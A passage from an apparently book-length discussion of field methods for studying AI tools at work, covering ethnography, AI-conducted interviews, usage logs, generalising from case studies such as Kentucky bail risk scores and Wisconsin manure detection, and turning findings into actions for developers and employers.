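Hughes, King and colleagues (1994) drew on projects in several settings to set out different ways of using ethnography, the close observation of people in their own surroundings, to inform the design of computer systems. *The Uses of Ethnography* lists four:

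- concurrent studies, in which fieldwork and design proceed together
- "quick and dirty" studies, which give designers a general idea of the setting in a short time
- evaluative studies, which check a design that already exists
- re-examination of earlier studies, which requires no new fieldwork

Re-examining an existing field study takes the least effort and is easy to forget. A hospital that is about to buy a detector for eye disease can read about the Thai clinics in an afternoon and ask the supplier what happens to photographs the detector rejects. It will still have to check its own lighting and referral rules.

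A quick and dirty study can reveal a good deal in a small workplace. For *Working with "Constant Interruption"*, Rouncefield, Hughes and colleagues (1994) spent four days in the office of a training centre, where a manager and three other employees booked rooms and meals for conferences. The manager hoped that more computing would reduce the paperwork. The researchers chose both quiet and busy days, sat in on a staff meeting, spent time with each worker and traced how documents moved around the office.

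They saw staff copy the details of each enquiry by hand from one form to another, which a shared database could have prevented. They also found that the office already had accounting software and other programs that nobody used, mainly because staff had little time to learn them. Four days were enough to discover a shortage of support that would also threaten any new system.

The office was an unusually easy place to study, because one person could see nearly all the work from a single room. The team described in *The Uses of Ethnography* had more trouble studying software engineers, whose work involved too many people and components for one fieldworker to keep track of. The team still learned that the tool it had planned to build for the engineers was misconceived, since it would work only if everyone on a project used it consistently.

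More time in the field does not always improve a design much. In their earlier work on air traffic control, the researchers alternated about four weeks of observation with long discussions with the designers. After about four rounds, they judged that more observation would add little and that controllers needed to try the system themselves. This was one team's judgement on one project, but it suggests planning several short visits and deciding after each whether another is worthwhile.

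In 2000 David Millen, a researcher at AT&T, proposed a similar approach called "rapid ethnography". It saves time by narrowing the question, choosing informants who know the setting well, sending more than one observer and having them analyse the notes together. In the pharmacy, two researchers might spend three days watching only what happens between an alarm and the pharmacist's response. They would probably notice that staff were rushing but miss a rule that applies only at the end of the month. Workers who have known them for only three days may also not admit to breaking rules.

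### Standing sites and remote sessions

A standing site is a workplace that has agreed to let researchers return. Penda's clinics were nearly one. The second trial could begin four days after the first study ended because the clinics, the software and the system for recording results were already in place. Researchers who know a site can also recognise a change in its targets or staffing without studying everything again.

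Standing sites take time and money to maintain, and research changes them. This probably happened at Penda, where the first study had introduced some of the second trial's comparison group to the tool. Ten of METR's original 16 programmers took part again, and those who return may differ from those who don't. A network of standing sites should therefore bring in a few new workplaces each year and compare them with the old ones.

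In a remote session, the researcher watches a worker's screen by video link or studies a recording of it. This saves travel and lets a team observe people in several cities on the same day, but the analysis can be slow. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, noting what the programmers were doing about every ten seconds. The recordings they labelled covered only 29% of the hours the programmers worked.

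A screen recording shows what someone opened, how long they looked at it and what they changed, but not a colleague leaning over to say that the alarm is always wrong, or a queue forming at the counter. The researcher can ask the worker to bring up written policies on the screen, but is more likely to miss shortages of staff or equipment. Remote sessions suit programmers and others who work mostly on a computer, but are a poor fit for nurses. Recording patients' records may also be unlawful or require lengthy approval that cancels the time saved.

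### Interviews conducted by an AI

An AI can interview thousands of people at once. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a version of the company's Claude model that drafts an interview plan, which human researchers then revise. The model conducts each interview in writing, choosing follow-up questions as it goes, and helps to analyse the transcripts. In the first test, it interviewed 1,250 working people for 10 to 15 minutes each, a total of between 210 and 310 hours, compared with about ten hours in Allegheny.

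Anthropic soon used the tool on a larger scale. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries took part in one week in December 2025. Analysis and publication still took about three months, until March 2026. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the same interviews to examine worries about jobs. In April, Anthropic (2026) began a monthly survey that invites a fresh random sample of people with personal accounts and asks, among other things, what has changed in their role or organisation.

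These interviews can reveal workplace policies and attitudes that examining the model would not, as long as people mention them. Some lawyers, accountants and health workers in the first test said they were barred from using AI at work. In the general sample of 1,000 workers, 69% mentioned that using AI could carry a stigma, and a fact-checker kept quiet about using it because a colleague hated it.

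But the interviewer had only each person's own account. It could not read the policy, watch whether anyone obeyed it or question the manager who wrote it. In the first test, 65% of participants said AI mainly worked with them on tasks and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of actual conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. This mismatch is a reason to be careful with people's descriptions of their habits, but it does not prove that participants were wrong, because the two groups were different people and users may revise Claude's answers after the conversation ends.

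The samples have gaps too. Anthropic recruited the first group through websites that pay people for small online jobs, and the later interviews reached active Claude users, so they missed people who had stopped using it. In spring 2026, Anthropic did not offer the interviewer in Claude for Work, its product for employers. Staff could take part through a personal account, but nobody could use the results to compare how ten people in the same office described the same rule.

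How well an AI interviews is less certain. Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to a written interview with either an AI or a person with some training. Both kinds of interview took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got roughly 65% more text from students. The researchers found no clear difference in how specific the answers were, though with so few students they could not rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. The AI malfunctioned on the first day, and the researchers discarded all four interviews it conducted that day.

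The AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own computers, so a stronger one might do better. An expert human interviewer might also have done better than the two in the study. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed people about being interviewed by an AI. Of 66 respondents, 19 thought the questions were too generic and 18 thought the interview lacked depth. The paper advises against relying on AI interviews alone when the topic is sensitive or when people need to discuss what is on a screen. Both conditions apply to a pharmacist explaining why an alarm went unread.

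The method would be more useful inside one organisation. A hospital could have an AI interview all its pharmacists in a day, then send a researcher to the two sites where their accounts differed most. Staff would need to know who could read the transcripts, since the employer's own tool protects them less than an independent researcher would.

### Usage logs

Logs record what people did with a system instead of what they remember. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic analyses its logs without having staff read individual conversations. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and the model gives each group a title. The system discards groups that contain too few users or might reveal private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose subjects were known,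 the system assigned 94% to the right category.

Clio's privacy rules are sensible, but they remove the details a workplace researcher most needs. They treat anything that could identify an organisation as private, so an analyst cannot tell whether two conversations came from the same pharmacy. The published results also excluded business customers. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it will miss a single case of extreme misuse. It does not record what anyone did after the conversation ended.

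Anthropic uses similar methods for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. These reports come out much faster than most field studies, but their data can still miss the latest model. The report published on 15 January 2026 used data from November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2026). The next report used a sample from 5 to 12 February and came out on 24 March, less than six weeks after the sample ended (Anthropic, 2026).

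The June report (Anthropic, 2026) is a good example of what logs can show. In a typical chat that produced a blog post or article, the user and Claude went back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers, the typical session that produced one contained a single human instruction. A researcher could learn from these logs that the choice of product affects how much people delegate, then visit an office to see whether anyone reads the article before it is published.

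Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that it had lacked information about what happened outside users' sessions. It linked the logs of about 9,700 people to their answers in the monthly survey, which covers opinions and expectations about work. The sample was still unusual, with roughly 30% in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

Employers can learn more from their own logs because they know which rules applied on which day. If the share of alarms that pharmacists close within two seconds doubled in the week a new target began, a manager would have good reason to suspect that the target was the cause. The logs alone could not rule out a software update that week as the cause, and they would not show what pharmacists had stopped doing to save time.

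### What each method can still see

| Method | Speed and cost | Policies | Support resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short visit | Days on site, plus access | Yes, if the researcher also collects the documents | Yes, at the times of the visit |
| Standing site | Costly to maintain, quick to revisit | Yes, including changes over time | Yes, including changes over time |
| Remote session | No travel, but recordings take long to analyse | Those that workers mention or show | Time and software; staffing and equipment less well |
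| AI-run interviews | Thousands in a week | Only as workers describe them | Only as workers describe them |
| Developer's usage logs | About $49 per 100,000 conversations with Clio | No | No |
| Employer's own logs | Cheap if the records exist | Only when matched with dated rules | Only when matched with rotas and training records |

A researcher with few days for fieldwork can sensibly start with whatever logs exist, use interviews to find out where problems might be, and do the fieldwork there. A researcher who has only the developer's logs should not draw conclusions from them about an employer's rules.

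### When to hold a rollout

An organisation should wait for a field study if the rollout could cause serious harm that would be hard to reverse or unlikely to come to light in time, and if the study could change the plan. Suppose a hospital intends to install drug-checking software and dismiss the second pharmacist, who checks every prescription. Two weeks of observation could show which dangers the pharmacist catches that the software misses. The hospital can install the software now and postpone the dismissal until the researcher has reported.

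Waiting can also hurt people. In the main part of Penda's first study, the tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. If a network with 10,000 visits a month delayed such a tool by a month, it would miss the chance to prevent about 700 errors. But in the first month at Penda, when the software was slow and coaching had not begun, the reduction in treatment errors was only about a third as large. At that rate, a network that spent a month fixing these problems before launch would miss the chance to prevent about 240 errors, far fewer than the main result suggests.

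A deployer can reasonably run the study and the rollout together when any harm is likely to be small and staff can easily return to the old procedure. The manager and the researcher should agree beforehand on what would make them pause the rollout, such as one patient receiving a dangerous drug combination after a pharmacist dismissed the alarm. A visit in the first fortnight will catch faults in the setup, and another after three or four months will show what people do once the novelty has gone. If the supplier changes the model between visits, the deployer can rerun its test cases at once and bring the researcher back early only if the errors or the staff's tasks have changed.

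A field study is not worth starting if it examines only the errors of a model that the deployer will replace before the results arrive. It is also not worth starting if nobody with authority over the rules, the budget or the contract is willing to act on the findings, unless the researcher is free to publish them for others to use. A study is also unnecessary when the answer is already known. For example, a manager who has established that staff lack the time to check AI summaries should spend the money on giving them that time.

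## Judging whether findings from one workplace hold elsewhere

A hospital that studies its own pharmacists can act on the findings at once, because they concern its own staff. Acting on findings is harder for the company that supplies the drug checker. If 10,000 pharmacies use its product and a researcher finds that staff at one of them close alarms unread to meet an hourly target, the company has to judge whether the same happens at the others.

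### Why a developer might ignore the finding

The developer has good reasons to change nothing. The pharmacy is one of its 10,000 customers, and the researcher may have gone there only because the manager agreed or was already worried. The developer didn't set the target and can't abolish it. It can change the software, but the change would affect every other pharmacy too. If the checker made everyone wait ten seconds before closing an alarm, rushed pharmacists might read more alarms, but careful pharmacists elsewhere would lose time on every one.

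The researcher may also be wrong about why the staff work as they do. The pharmacy has one manager, one target, one layout and one group of patients, and any of these might be the cause. If a developer redesigned its product after every such report, the changes would depend on which workplaces researchers happened to visit.

### The reply from case-study method

Robert Yin's textbook *Case Study Research*, first published in 1984, distinguishes between statistical generalisation, which goes from a sample to a population, and analytic generalisation, which goes from a case to a theory. Experiments also generalise in the second way. A chemist who mixes two substances can conclude that they react under certain conditions without sampling the world's laboratories. The pharmacy case likewise supports the claim that an hourly target can lead staff to close alarms unread if it leaves no time for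 checking, but it provides no estimate of how many pharmacies have the problem.

Bent Flyvbjerg argues in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006) that a well-chosen case can be more informative than a typical one. A single counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens. If a harm appears where it seemed least likely, such as in a pharmacy with plenty of experienced staff, it probably also occurs in less favourable workplaces.

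Allen Lee and Richard Baskerville take a stricter view in *Generalizing Generalizability in Information Systems Research* (2003), where they argue that a theory developed in one setting remains unconfirmed in another until somebody tests it there. They apply the same standard to large studies. A survey of 5,000 employees at one firm describes that firm more precisely than 20 interviews would, but is no better as evidence about other firms.

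This is a good answer to the charge that one case proves nothing, but a developer that knows of 50 problems and can fix five also needs to know which are common. If it doesn't know which of its customers set hourly targets, it can't use a claim about pharmacies with targets to decide where to look. Counterexamples are also of limited use, since few developers claim that every pharmacist reads every alarm.

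The most serious weakness of studying a single workplace is that the researcher has to guess which of its many features caused the result. Research on risk scores in Pennsylvania and Kentucky shows how easily that guess could be wrong.

### Overrides that widened a racial gap

The effect of human judgement on racial disparities in one workplace may not hold in another. In Allegheny County, staff overrides roughly halved the racial gap that the risk score alone would have produced, but in Kentucky's bail courts human judgement widened the gap.

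Kentucky became one of the first American states to require judges to use a risk assessment before trial, as The Intercept (2020) reported. A court officer scored each defendant from 0 to 24 by adding up points for 12 factors, such as earlier failures to appear in court. The officer then told a judge by phone whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), and the judge decided within minutes.

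*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a law that, from June 2011, recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so Albright used them as a comparison group. The rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants was 31% before the law took effect, and it then rose by 15 percentage points relative to the change for high-risk defendants.

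The law had also made it compulsory for judges to hear the risk level, which had been optional. To separate this from the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it:

- After the law, defendants just below were 12.7 points more likely to get lenient bail.
- Before the law, they were already 6.5 points more likely to get it.
- The difference, 6.2 points, is the estimated effect of the recommendation.

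Albright calculated that judges had already been hearing the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is an increase of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30% to 40% of the rate for defendants just above the cut-off.

A March 2024 version of the paper also compared the effects by race, although the main text of the 2025 revision leaves this out. Using 119,427 cases with white defendants and 22,662 with Black defendants, Albright found that the rate of lenient bail rose by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. These figures cover the whole change in the law, including the compulsory risk levels. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, compared with 3.3 points if judges had followed the recommendation every time.

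### Why the results differed

When people depart from a tool's advice equally often for both races, they automatically narrow a racial gap. Kentucky's judges gave lenient bail to roughly 46% of the defendants for whom the law recommended it (the original 31% plus the 15-point increase). If that share had been the same for both races, the gap would have been at most 0.46 × 3.3, or about 1.5 points. Allegheny's staff closed fairly similar shares of the high-scoring reports about Black and white children, so their departures narrowed a large gap. Kentucky's gap was small to begin with, and its judges departed from the advice more often for Black defendants.

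Most of that difference arose between judges, who varied widely in how closely they followed the tool's recommendations, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). When Albright compared defendants who came before the same judge, the racial difference in the law's effect shrank by 75%, and what remained could have been due to chance. A judge's response to the recommendation was 4.1 points smaller for every ten-point increase in the share of Black defendants the judge saw.

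This can happen even if every judge treats both races alike. In an invented example, a rural judge sees 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and a city judge sees 500 of each. After a new law, the rural judge grants lenient bail 20 percentage points more often to everyone, and the city judge five points more often.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rural court, up 20 points | 900 | 100 |
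| City court, up 5 points | 500 | 500 |
| Average increase across both courts | 14.6 points | 7.5 points |

This could not have happened in the Allegheny study, which covered one hotline in one county. Much of the contrast therefore comes from comparing a single office with a whole state. For the same reason, a researcher who spent a month in one Kentucky courtroom would probably have seen little sign of the problem.

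The reason judges with more Black defendants responded less is uncertain. Albright suggests that the recommendation protects elected judges from blame when someone they release commits a crime, and that judges may expect less protection in racially mixed counties. Allegheny's screeners and supervisors do not face voters, which could be an important difference. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural, so something else about city courts could be responsible.

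Overriding the tool was also much easier in Kentucky. A judge only had to say a few words by phone, such as "flight risk", while Allegheny's staff had to follow an extra procedure to close a report with a mandatory screen-in. That helps explain why overrides were common in Kentucky, but not why they were more common for Black defendants. Kentucky's judges also had only minutes to learn about a case. If haste had led them to rely on stereotypes, we would expect a clear racial difference within each judge's decisions, but Albright found little evidence of one.

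The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but they do support a narrower claim than "human judgement reduces bias". Where a tool's advice differs greatly by race and staff override it about equally often for each group, overrides should narrow the gap between groups. Where separate offices serve different populations, unequal use of the tool can widen the gap across the whole system. Anyone applying the Allegheny result elsewhere should check which of these conditions holds there.

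### Comparisons that keep something constant

A comparison is easier to interpret when the sites have more in common. In Wisconsin, the state's environmental regulator and an advocacy group, the Environmental Law and Policy Center, tried the same model during the same two months of 2023. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, describe the model, which searches satellite images for manure spread on fields in winter, when it can easily wash into rivers. Each organisation sent people to check the model's detections.

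| | Regulator | Advocacy group |
|---|---|---|
| Detections received | 533 | 536 |
| Followed up in the field | 123 | 383 |
| Manure confirmed | 64 | 93 |
| View of the tool | Doubtful unless it improved | Favourable |

Both organisations confirmed about 35% of the model's most confident detections, but they disagreed about the model's usefulness because they had different goals. The regulator was looking for clear violations, and only 11 of its 64 confirmed cases qualified. Most of the others involved farms too small for the winter ban to apply, or manure that farmers said they had spread before the ban began on 1 February. The advocacy group wanted to document the pollution whether or not it was legal.

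The regulator's staff normally learned of only one or two winter violations a year through complaints, so 11 was a large increase. They still felt they had done a lot of work for little result. A developer who heard only from them might have concluded that the model was inaccurate, and one who heard only from the advocacy group might have missed the need to filter out legal spreading.

The evidence that accuracy was similar is weaker than the evidence on usefulness. The organisations selected their detections differently, and the regulator's office staff removed obvious mistakes before anyone visited a field. Only five detections were followed up by both organisations, which agreed on four of them.

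Work practices may differ even between departments of the same employer. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and assess the age of children's bones. In all three departments, the tools often contradicted the radiologists' first judgement without an explanation, but the radiologists in only one department regularly took the AI's results into account. Those radiologists had developed ways of questioning the results and comparing them with their own reasoning.

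Since all three departments belonged to the same hospital, its general policies cannot fully explain the difference. But the departments also had different tasks and tools, so the study does not show that the radiologists' habits alone caused it. Because departments in the same hospital can differ this way, a researcher who visits only one should not report the result as a finding about the whole hospital.

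Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups, compared places with much less in common. *AI and Job Quality* (Bell, 2022) draws on diaries that 78 workers kept about AI at work and interviews with 47 of them.

| Region | Job | Diaries | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Call-centre agent | 20 | 11 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Labelling images and video to train AI | 41 | 28 |
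| United States | Warehouse worker | 17 | 8 |

Region, job and technology changed together, so the study cannot show that Indian workers, for instance, respond to AI differently from Americans. More than half the participants also worked for a single company in Africa, which had introduced them to the researchers. The themes that appeared in all three regions are more useful. One was that managers' decisions shaped whether AI made a job better or worse. A pattern that recurs across such different settings is less likely to depend on a particular region, job or technology, although the researchers were looking for common themes and might have paid less attention to exceptions.

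The most informative comparison is between call-centre employers in India. Their software monitored conversations and prompted agents to slow down, speak more quietly or offer a particular solution. Some employers treated these prompts as suggestions, while others expected agents to follow them in all but extreme circumstances. Both groups of agents said the software was sometimes wrong, but those who could ignore it felt more in control of the service they gave. The job, country and type of software were the same, so the employers' rules are a plausible explanation for this difference.

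### Writing a rule and trying to break it

A researcher who wants a finding to be useful elsewhere should write it in the form "where X holds, expect Y". For the pharmacy, the rule might be: "Where managers count prescriptions per hour and give no credit for checking, expect pharmacists to close alarms unread at busy times." Another pharmacy should be able to check X without a field study, and a second researcher should be able to measure Y. "Where the culture is poor, expect misuse" is too vague to check or measure in this way.

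The rule can be broader if other cases support it. Price Waterhouse gave its consultants no paid time to learn Lotus Notes, while Ernst & Young paid people to maintain its shared knowledge. These cases might suggest that staff will probably neglect a necessary task if their employer does not pay for it. This rule covers many more workplaces but is more likely to be wrong, since some professionals will do the task in the evening because they think it matters.

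The next site should be the one where the finding is most likely to fail. Results from a second pharmacy much like the first would be easy to interpret, but the researcher would learn little from them.

| Next pharmacy | If staff close alarms unread | If staff read them |
|---|---|---|
| Has the target, but also experienced staff and few false alarms | The rule has survived a hard test | The target may matter only when staff are inexperienced or most alarms are false |
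| Has no target, but many false alarms | False alarms may be enough to cause the problem | The result fits the rule |

If the rule fails, the researcher should add the missing condition and test the new version at another site. But a researcher can always make the rule fit by adding an exception for each pharmacy that breaks it, and after several exceptions the rule will describe only the pharmacies already visited.

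To pool their results, the researchers need to have recorded the same basic facts at every site: whether X was present, how often Y happened and how many cases they watched. They also need a record of which similar sites refused to take part. They should include sites where nothing went wrong. Otherwise, they could find that every pharmacy with unread alarms had a target and miss that most pharmacies without unread alarms had one too.

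Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, pooled research on AI in American social work, home health care and school teaching. They identified six recurring failures, including leaving workers out of the design, testing AI in ways that favoured it, and blaming workers for its faults. They argue that these failures both result from and reinforce a tendency to undervalue the workers' expertise. Finding similar problems in three occupations makes this argument more plausible, but the researchers chose occupations that they had experience in and that they say society undervalues. Studying surgeons or airline pilots in the same way would show whether the failures are less common where employers respect workers' expertise.

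### What a handful of sites can rule out

Sites chosen to test a rule cannot show how common a problem is, because the researcher picked them for being unusual. Estimating how common it is requires a random sample of the organisations that use the product, and a small sample gives an imprecise estimate.

The formula for the hotline calls works for sites too: if a proportion *p* of them have a harm, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with finding nothing, at 95% confidence:

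*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Random sites visited, none with the harm | Share of all sites that could still have it | Out of 10,000 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 11 | 24% | 2,400 |
| 17 | 16% | 1,600 |
| 59 | 5% | 500 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |

Google's researchers visited 11 clinics in Thailand, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews covered 17 local authorities in Britain. Both studies are large for fieldwork. But even if each had sampled at random and found no cases of a particular harm, that harm could still have affected almost a quarter of all clinics or a sixth of all authorities.

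The calculation assumes that researchers notice the harm wherever it exists. If a visit reveals it only half the time, finding no harm in 11 visits is consistent with its presence in up to 48% of organisations. Researchers are unlikely to visit 299 organisations to rule out a harm that affects one in 100.

Small samples are much better at showing that a problem is common than that it is rare. If researchers found the same harm at all 11 randomly chosen sites, they could be 95% confident that it affected at least 76% of organisations. A developer with this result would have little excuse for waiting for a larger study.

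### Why a developer should want sites to differ

Differences between sites help a developer locate the cause of a problem. If pharmacists miss the same kind of warning at every site, the developer should suspect the model or the screen, but if they miss it only at some sites, the developer should ask what those sites have in common. An average across sites can hide these differences. Kentucky's overall increase of 15 points in lenient bail, for example, does not show how differently judges responded from county to county.

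Differences between workplaces can also show the developer how to help one group of customers without inconveniencing the rest. In Wisconsin, the regulator needed a filter for manure spread before February, but the advocacy group did not. The developers might build one by comparing earlier satellite images. The maker of the Indian call-centre software could let agents dismiss a prompt without their managers seeing it, at least by default. If pharmacists ignored alarms mainly where the checker's own reports ranked staff by speed, its developer could remove the ranking without changing the alarms.

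A developer with 10,000 customers is better placed than any academic to find such differences, if its contracts allow it to analyse their logs. For example, it could calculate the share of alarms that staff at each pharmacy close within two seconds, then send researchers to a few pharmacies where that share is very high and a few where it is very low.

Some of the differences will be due to chance, especially at sites with few cases. If a judge grants lenient bail in 46% of cases over the long run, the rate in any 50 decisions could easily be 14 points higher or lower. Albright's comparison of individual judges included only the 114 of 433 who had made at least 50 decisions both before and after the law, but these judges still accounted for 97.5% of the cases. A developer should set a similar minimum and check that a pharmacy is still unusual in the next month's records before sending anyone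 there.

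## Passing findings to those who can act on them

Researchers who study workplaces have long disagreed about what they should provide to the people who build software. In the 1990s many of them worked in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), a field that studies how groups use computers and designs systems to help them. Plowman, Rogers and Ramage (1995) reviewed the field's workplace studies in *What Are Workplace Studies For?* and found a tension between explaining how people work and giving designers something they could use.

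### The dispute over "implications for design"

Plowman's team surveyed 75 papers and found few specific guidelines for designers. Schmidt (1998) recounts in *The critical role of workplace studies in CSCW* that they attributed this to how few projects had produced a prototype. They also suspected that detailed accounts of social life were in the wrong form for developers. For example, a programmer who reads 30 pages on how nurses hand over patients still has to decide what to put on the screen.

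Schmidt thought the debate had confused two tasks. One is to work out what a particular system for a particular workplace should do. The other is to change how designers think about work in general. Lucy Suchman and Eleanor Wynn did the second around 1980, when they showed that written procedures do not determine what office staff do, as sellers of "office automation" had assumed. Their studies did not specify features, but they helped to set the agenda for CSCW. Schmidt considered the second task crucial and the first "highly problematical", because an analyst can recommend specific features only when the technology is mature enough for its options to be known.

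In *Implications for Design*, Dourish (2006) objected that reviewers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, expected reports of fieldwork to end with a section called "Implications for Design" and tended to give papers without one a poor review. Dourish argued that this was the wrong way to judge ethnography. An ethnographer interprets a setting as well as recording it, and a list of features leaves out the interpretation. Such a list also implies that users merely receive a design, although they adapt technology as they work with it. Sometimes the most useful result of fieldwork is advice on what not to build.

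In *Responsibilities and Implications*, Dourish (2007) gave examples of how ethnography can help designers, because some readers had concluded that he thought it was no use to them. One example was Lila Abu-Lughod's study of Bedouin in Egypt, who seemed stoical in conversation but expressed sadness and longing in short fragments of poetry. Dourish took this and similar research to suggest that people produce emotion together, in ways their culture shapes. Many designers had treated emotion as a private state for a computer to detect. A designer who accepts Dourish's argument would build a different system, even though Abu-Lughod wrote nothing about computers.

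These positions conflict less than they seem to. Dourish was defending ethnography, which involves long immersion in a culture. He described contextual inquiry as a separate method, aimed mainly at design, for people without the time or training for ethnography. A researcher who spends two weeks in a pharmacy to advise on its drug checker therefore can't use his argument to excuse a report that nobody can act on. But counting design guidelines is too narrow a test of that report, because it would leave out advice such as telling Price Waterhouse to pay its consultants for the hours they spent learning Lotus Notes.

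### One finding, five actions

Suppose a study of the imaginary pharmacy finds that pharmacists close most alarms unread at busy times. Most alarms are false, and many repeat a warning the doctor has already considered. The manager's hourly target does not count checking. This finding could lead to any of five actions.

| Action | In the pharmacy | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| New test case | Test whether the model repeats a warning that the doctor has already answered | Developer |
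| Interface change | Show severe alarms separately from minor ones | Developer, or the pharmacy if the settings allow it |
| Condition of use | Leave time spent on severe alarms out of the hourly target | The developer can put it in the contract; only the pharmacy can carry it out |
| Training | Let staff practise on typical true and false alarms | Pharmacy, with examples from the developer |
| Decision not to deploy | Keep the old procedure at branches that cannot spare time for checking | Pharmacy's owner; the developer can also refuse to sell |

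To turn the finding into a test case, the researcher has to pick out the part of the problem that comes from the model, because a model test contains no pharmacists. Suppose the checker raises about 55 alarms for every 1,000 prescriptions, 50 of them false, and 20 of the false alarms repeat a warning the doctor has already answered in the patient's record. The developer can write pairs of invented prescriptions that are identical except for the doctor's note. The model should raise an alarm only when the note is missing. Some other notes should mention both drugs without justifying the combination, to catch a model that merely looks for the drugs' names. The developer should also rerun the original drug test to check whether the model now misses more dangerous prescriptions.

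If the developer removed all 20 repeated warnings, 35 alarms would remain, 30 of them false. The share of false alarms would fall only from 91% to 86%, which pharmacists might hardly notice. But if a proper check takes three minutes, checking every alarm would take 105 minutes instead of 165, though the pharmacy would still have to find that time.

The developer could change the interface to prompt staff for a reason only when they close a severe alarm. With a prompt for every alarm, rushed staff would probably pick the first reason on the list. Before releasing the change, the developer could test both versions of the screen on volunteers working to an hourly target.

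A condition of use should be specific enough for someone to check. For example, an auditor can check a rule about the hourly target against the manager's spreadsheet. A condition such as "Users must exercise professional judgement" is impossible to check, and mainly helps the developer blame the pharmacist if something goes wrong.

Training helps pharmacists who cannot tell a serious alarm from a trivial one, but it does little for those who can tell the difference and have no time. Managers may still prefer training because they can order it without changing a target or a contract. Ordering training can also imply that staff are at fault. In their 2025 review, Kawakami and colleagues describe AI developers and school districts that often blamed disappointing results on teachers' supposed incompetence, without properly considering whether the software was badly designed.

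The decision not to deploy the checker depends on what it replaced. If pharmacists still check prescriptions as they did before, an alarm closed unread leaves the patient no worse off than having no alarm, but it could be fatal if the owner has dismissed the second pharmacist because of the software. In that case, the owner might reinstate the second pharmacist, or withdraw the checker from the busiest branches only. Kawakami and colleagues cite social services agencies that abandoned decision aids after frontline workers objected.

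### What the developer of a general-purpose model can change

The table treats the developer as one company, but one company may train a general-purpose model and another may build the drug checker on top of it. The first company does not design the pharmacist's screen or set the alarm threshold, and may not know that the pharmacy exists.

The model's developer can still act on faults that would appear in many products. If its model overlooks a doctor's note, it may also overlook a lawyer's note on a contract. The developer can add both kinds of case to its tests, retrain the model and warn its customers about the fault. But any change to the model reaches everyone who uses it. Training it to give fewer warnings about drugs might suit pharmacists but endanger someone at home who asks whether two medicines are safe together. It is safer to train the model to follow a product's instructions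 about when to give a warning, and let the maker of the drug checker write those instructions.

Only the pharmacy can change its targets and rota or decide whether to keep the second pharmacist, and no change to the model will give a pharmacist more time.

A researcher should therefore write a separate document for each recipient. The model's developer needs invented cases with the correct answers and the reasons for them. The maker of the drug checker also needs to know how often each kind of alarm went unread, which version of the software was running and what was on the screen. The pharmacy's manager needs to know how many minutes a day the checks require and how many the schedule allows. If all three receive the same 60-page report, each can easily decide that the problem belongs to one of the others. It also helps to ask each recipient to decide what to do by a certain date, and to give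 a reason if they decide to do nothing.

### What Allegheny County changed

Complaints from staff can change a model, as happened with Allegheny County's screening tool. Kawakami and colleagues say the allegation categories were added to the model in 2018 because workers wanted them, and the developers' account, published by Allegheny County Department of Human Services in 2019, is similar. Screeners had long relied heavily on what the caller alleged, so a score that ignored the allegations may have seemed less credible to them.

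The same revision made a larger change to what the tool predicted. The first version had two models. One estimated the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years, and the other the risk that somebody would report the child again if the county closed the case. Screeners saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. For example, if an older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for another report, and a younger one scored 7 and 11, they saw 15.

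The county dropped the second model for several reasons:

- A high score could simply mean that parents in a custody dispute kept reporting each other.
- Black children were more overrepresented in reports to the hotline than at any later stage, so a model that predicted reports tended to give them high scores.
- Screening staff were finding that high scores from this model fitted less well with the cases they thought needed investigation.
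- Hospital records of children's injuries suggested that the model added nothing useful to the other one.

This is a good example of how an organisation can use what its staff say. Together, the staff's doubts and the hospital records made a strong case for removing the model. The doubts alone might have reflected resistance to the tool, and the records would not have explained what was wrong.

It is harder to tell whether the new version was better. The developers measured accuracy as the chance that the model would score a randomly chosen case that ended in removal higher than one that did not. Guessing would score 50%. The new version scored 76.0%, and the developers originally reported 76.9% to 78.3% for the old one. But the old figure was too high, because they had let some siblings appear in both the data used to build the model and the data used to test it. For the new version, they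 also changed the statistical method and removed data on public benefits and most of the data on mental health and addiction services. Given all these differences, nobody can isolate the effect of adding allegations.

The revision also did not end the complaints about feuding parents, which researchers still heard in 2021. The tool no longer predicted future reports, but it still used past reports to predict removal.

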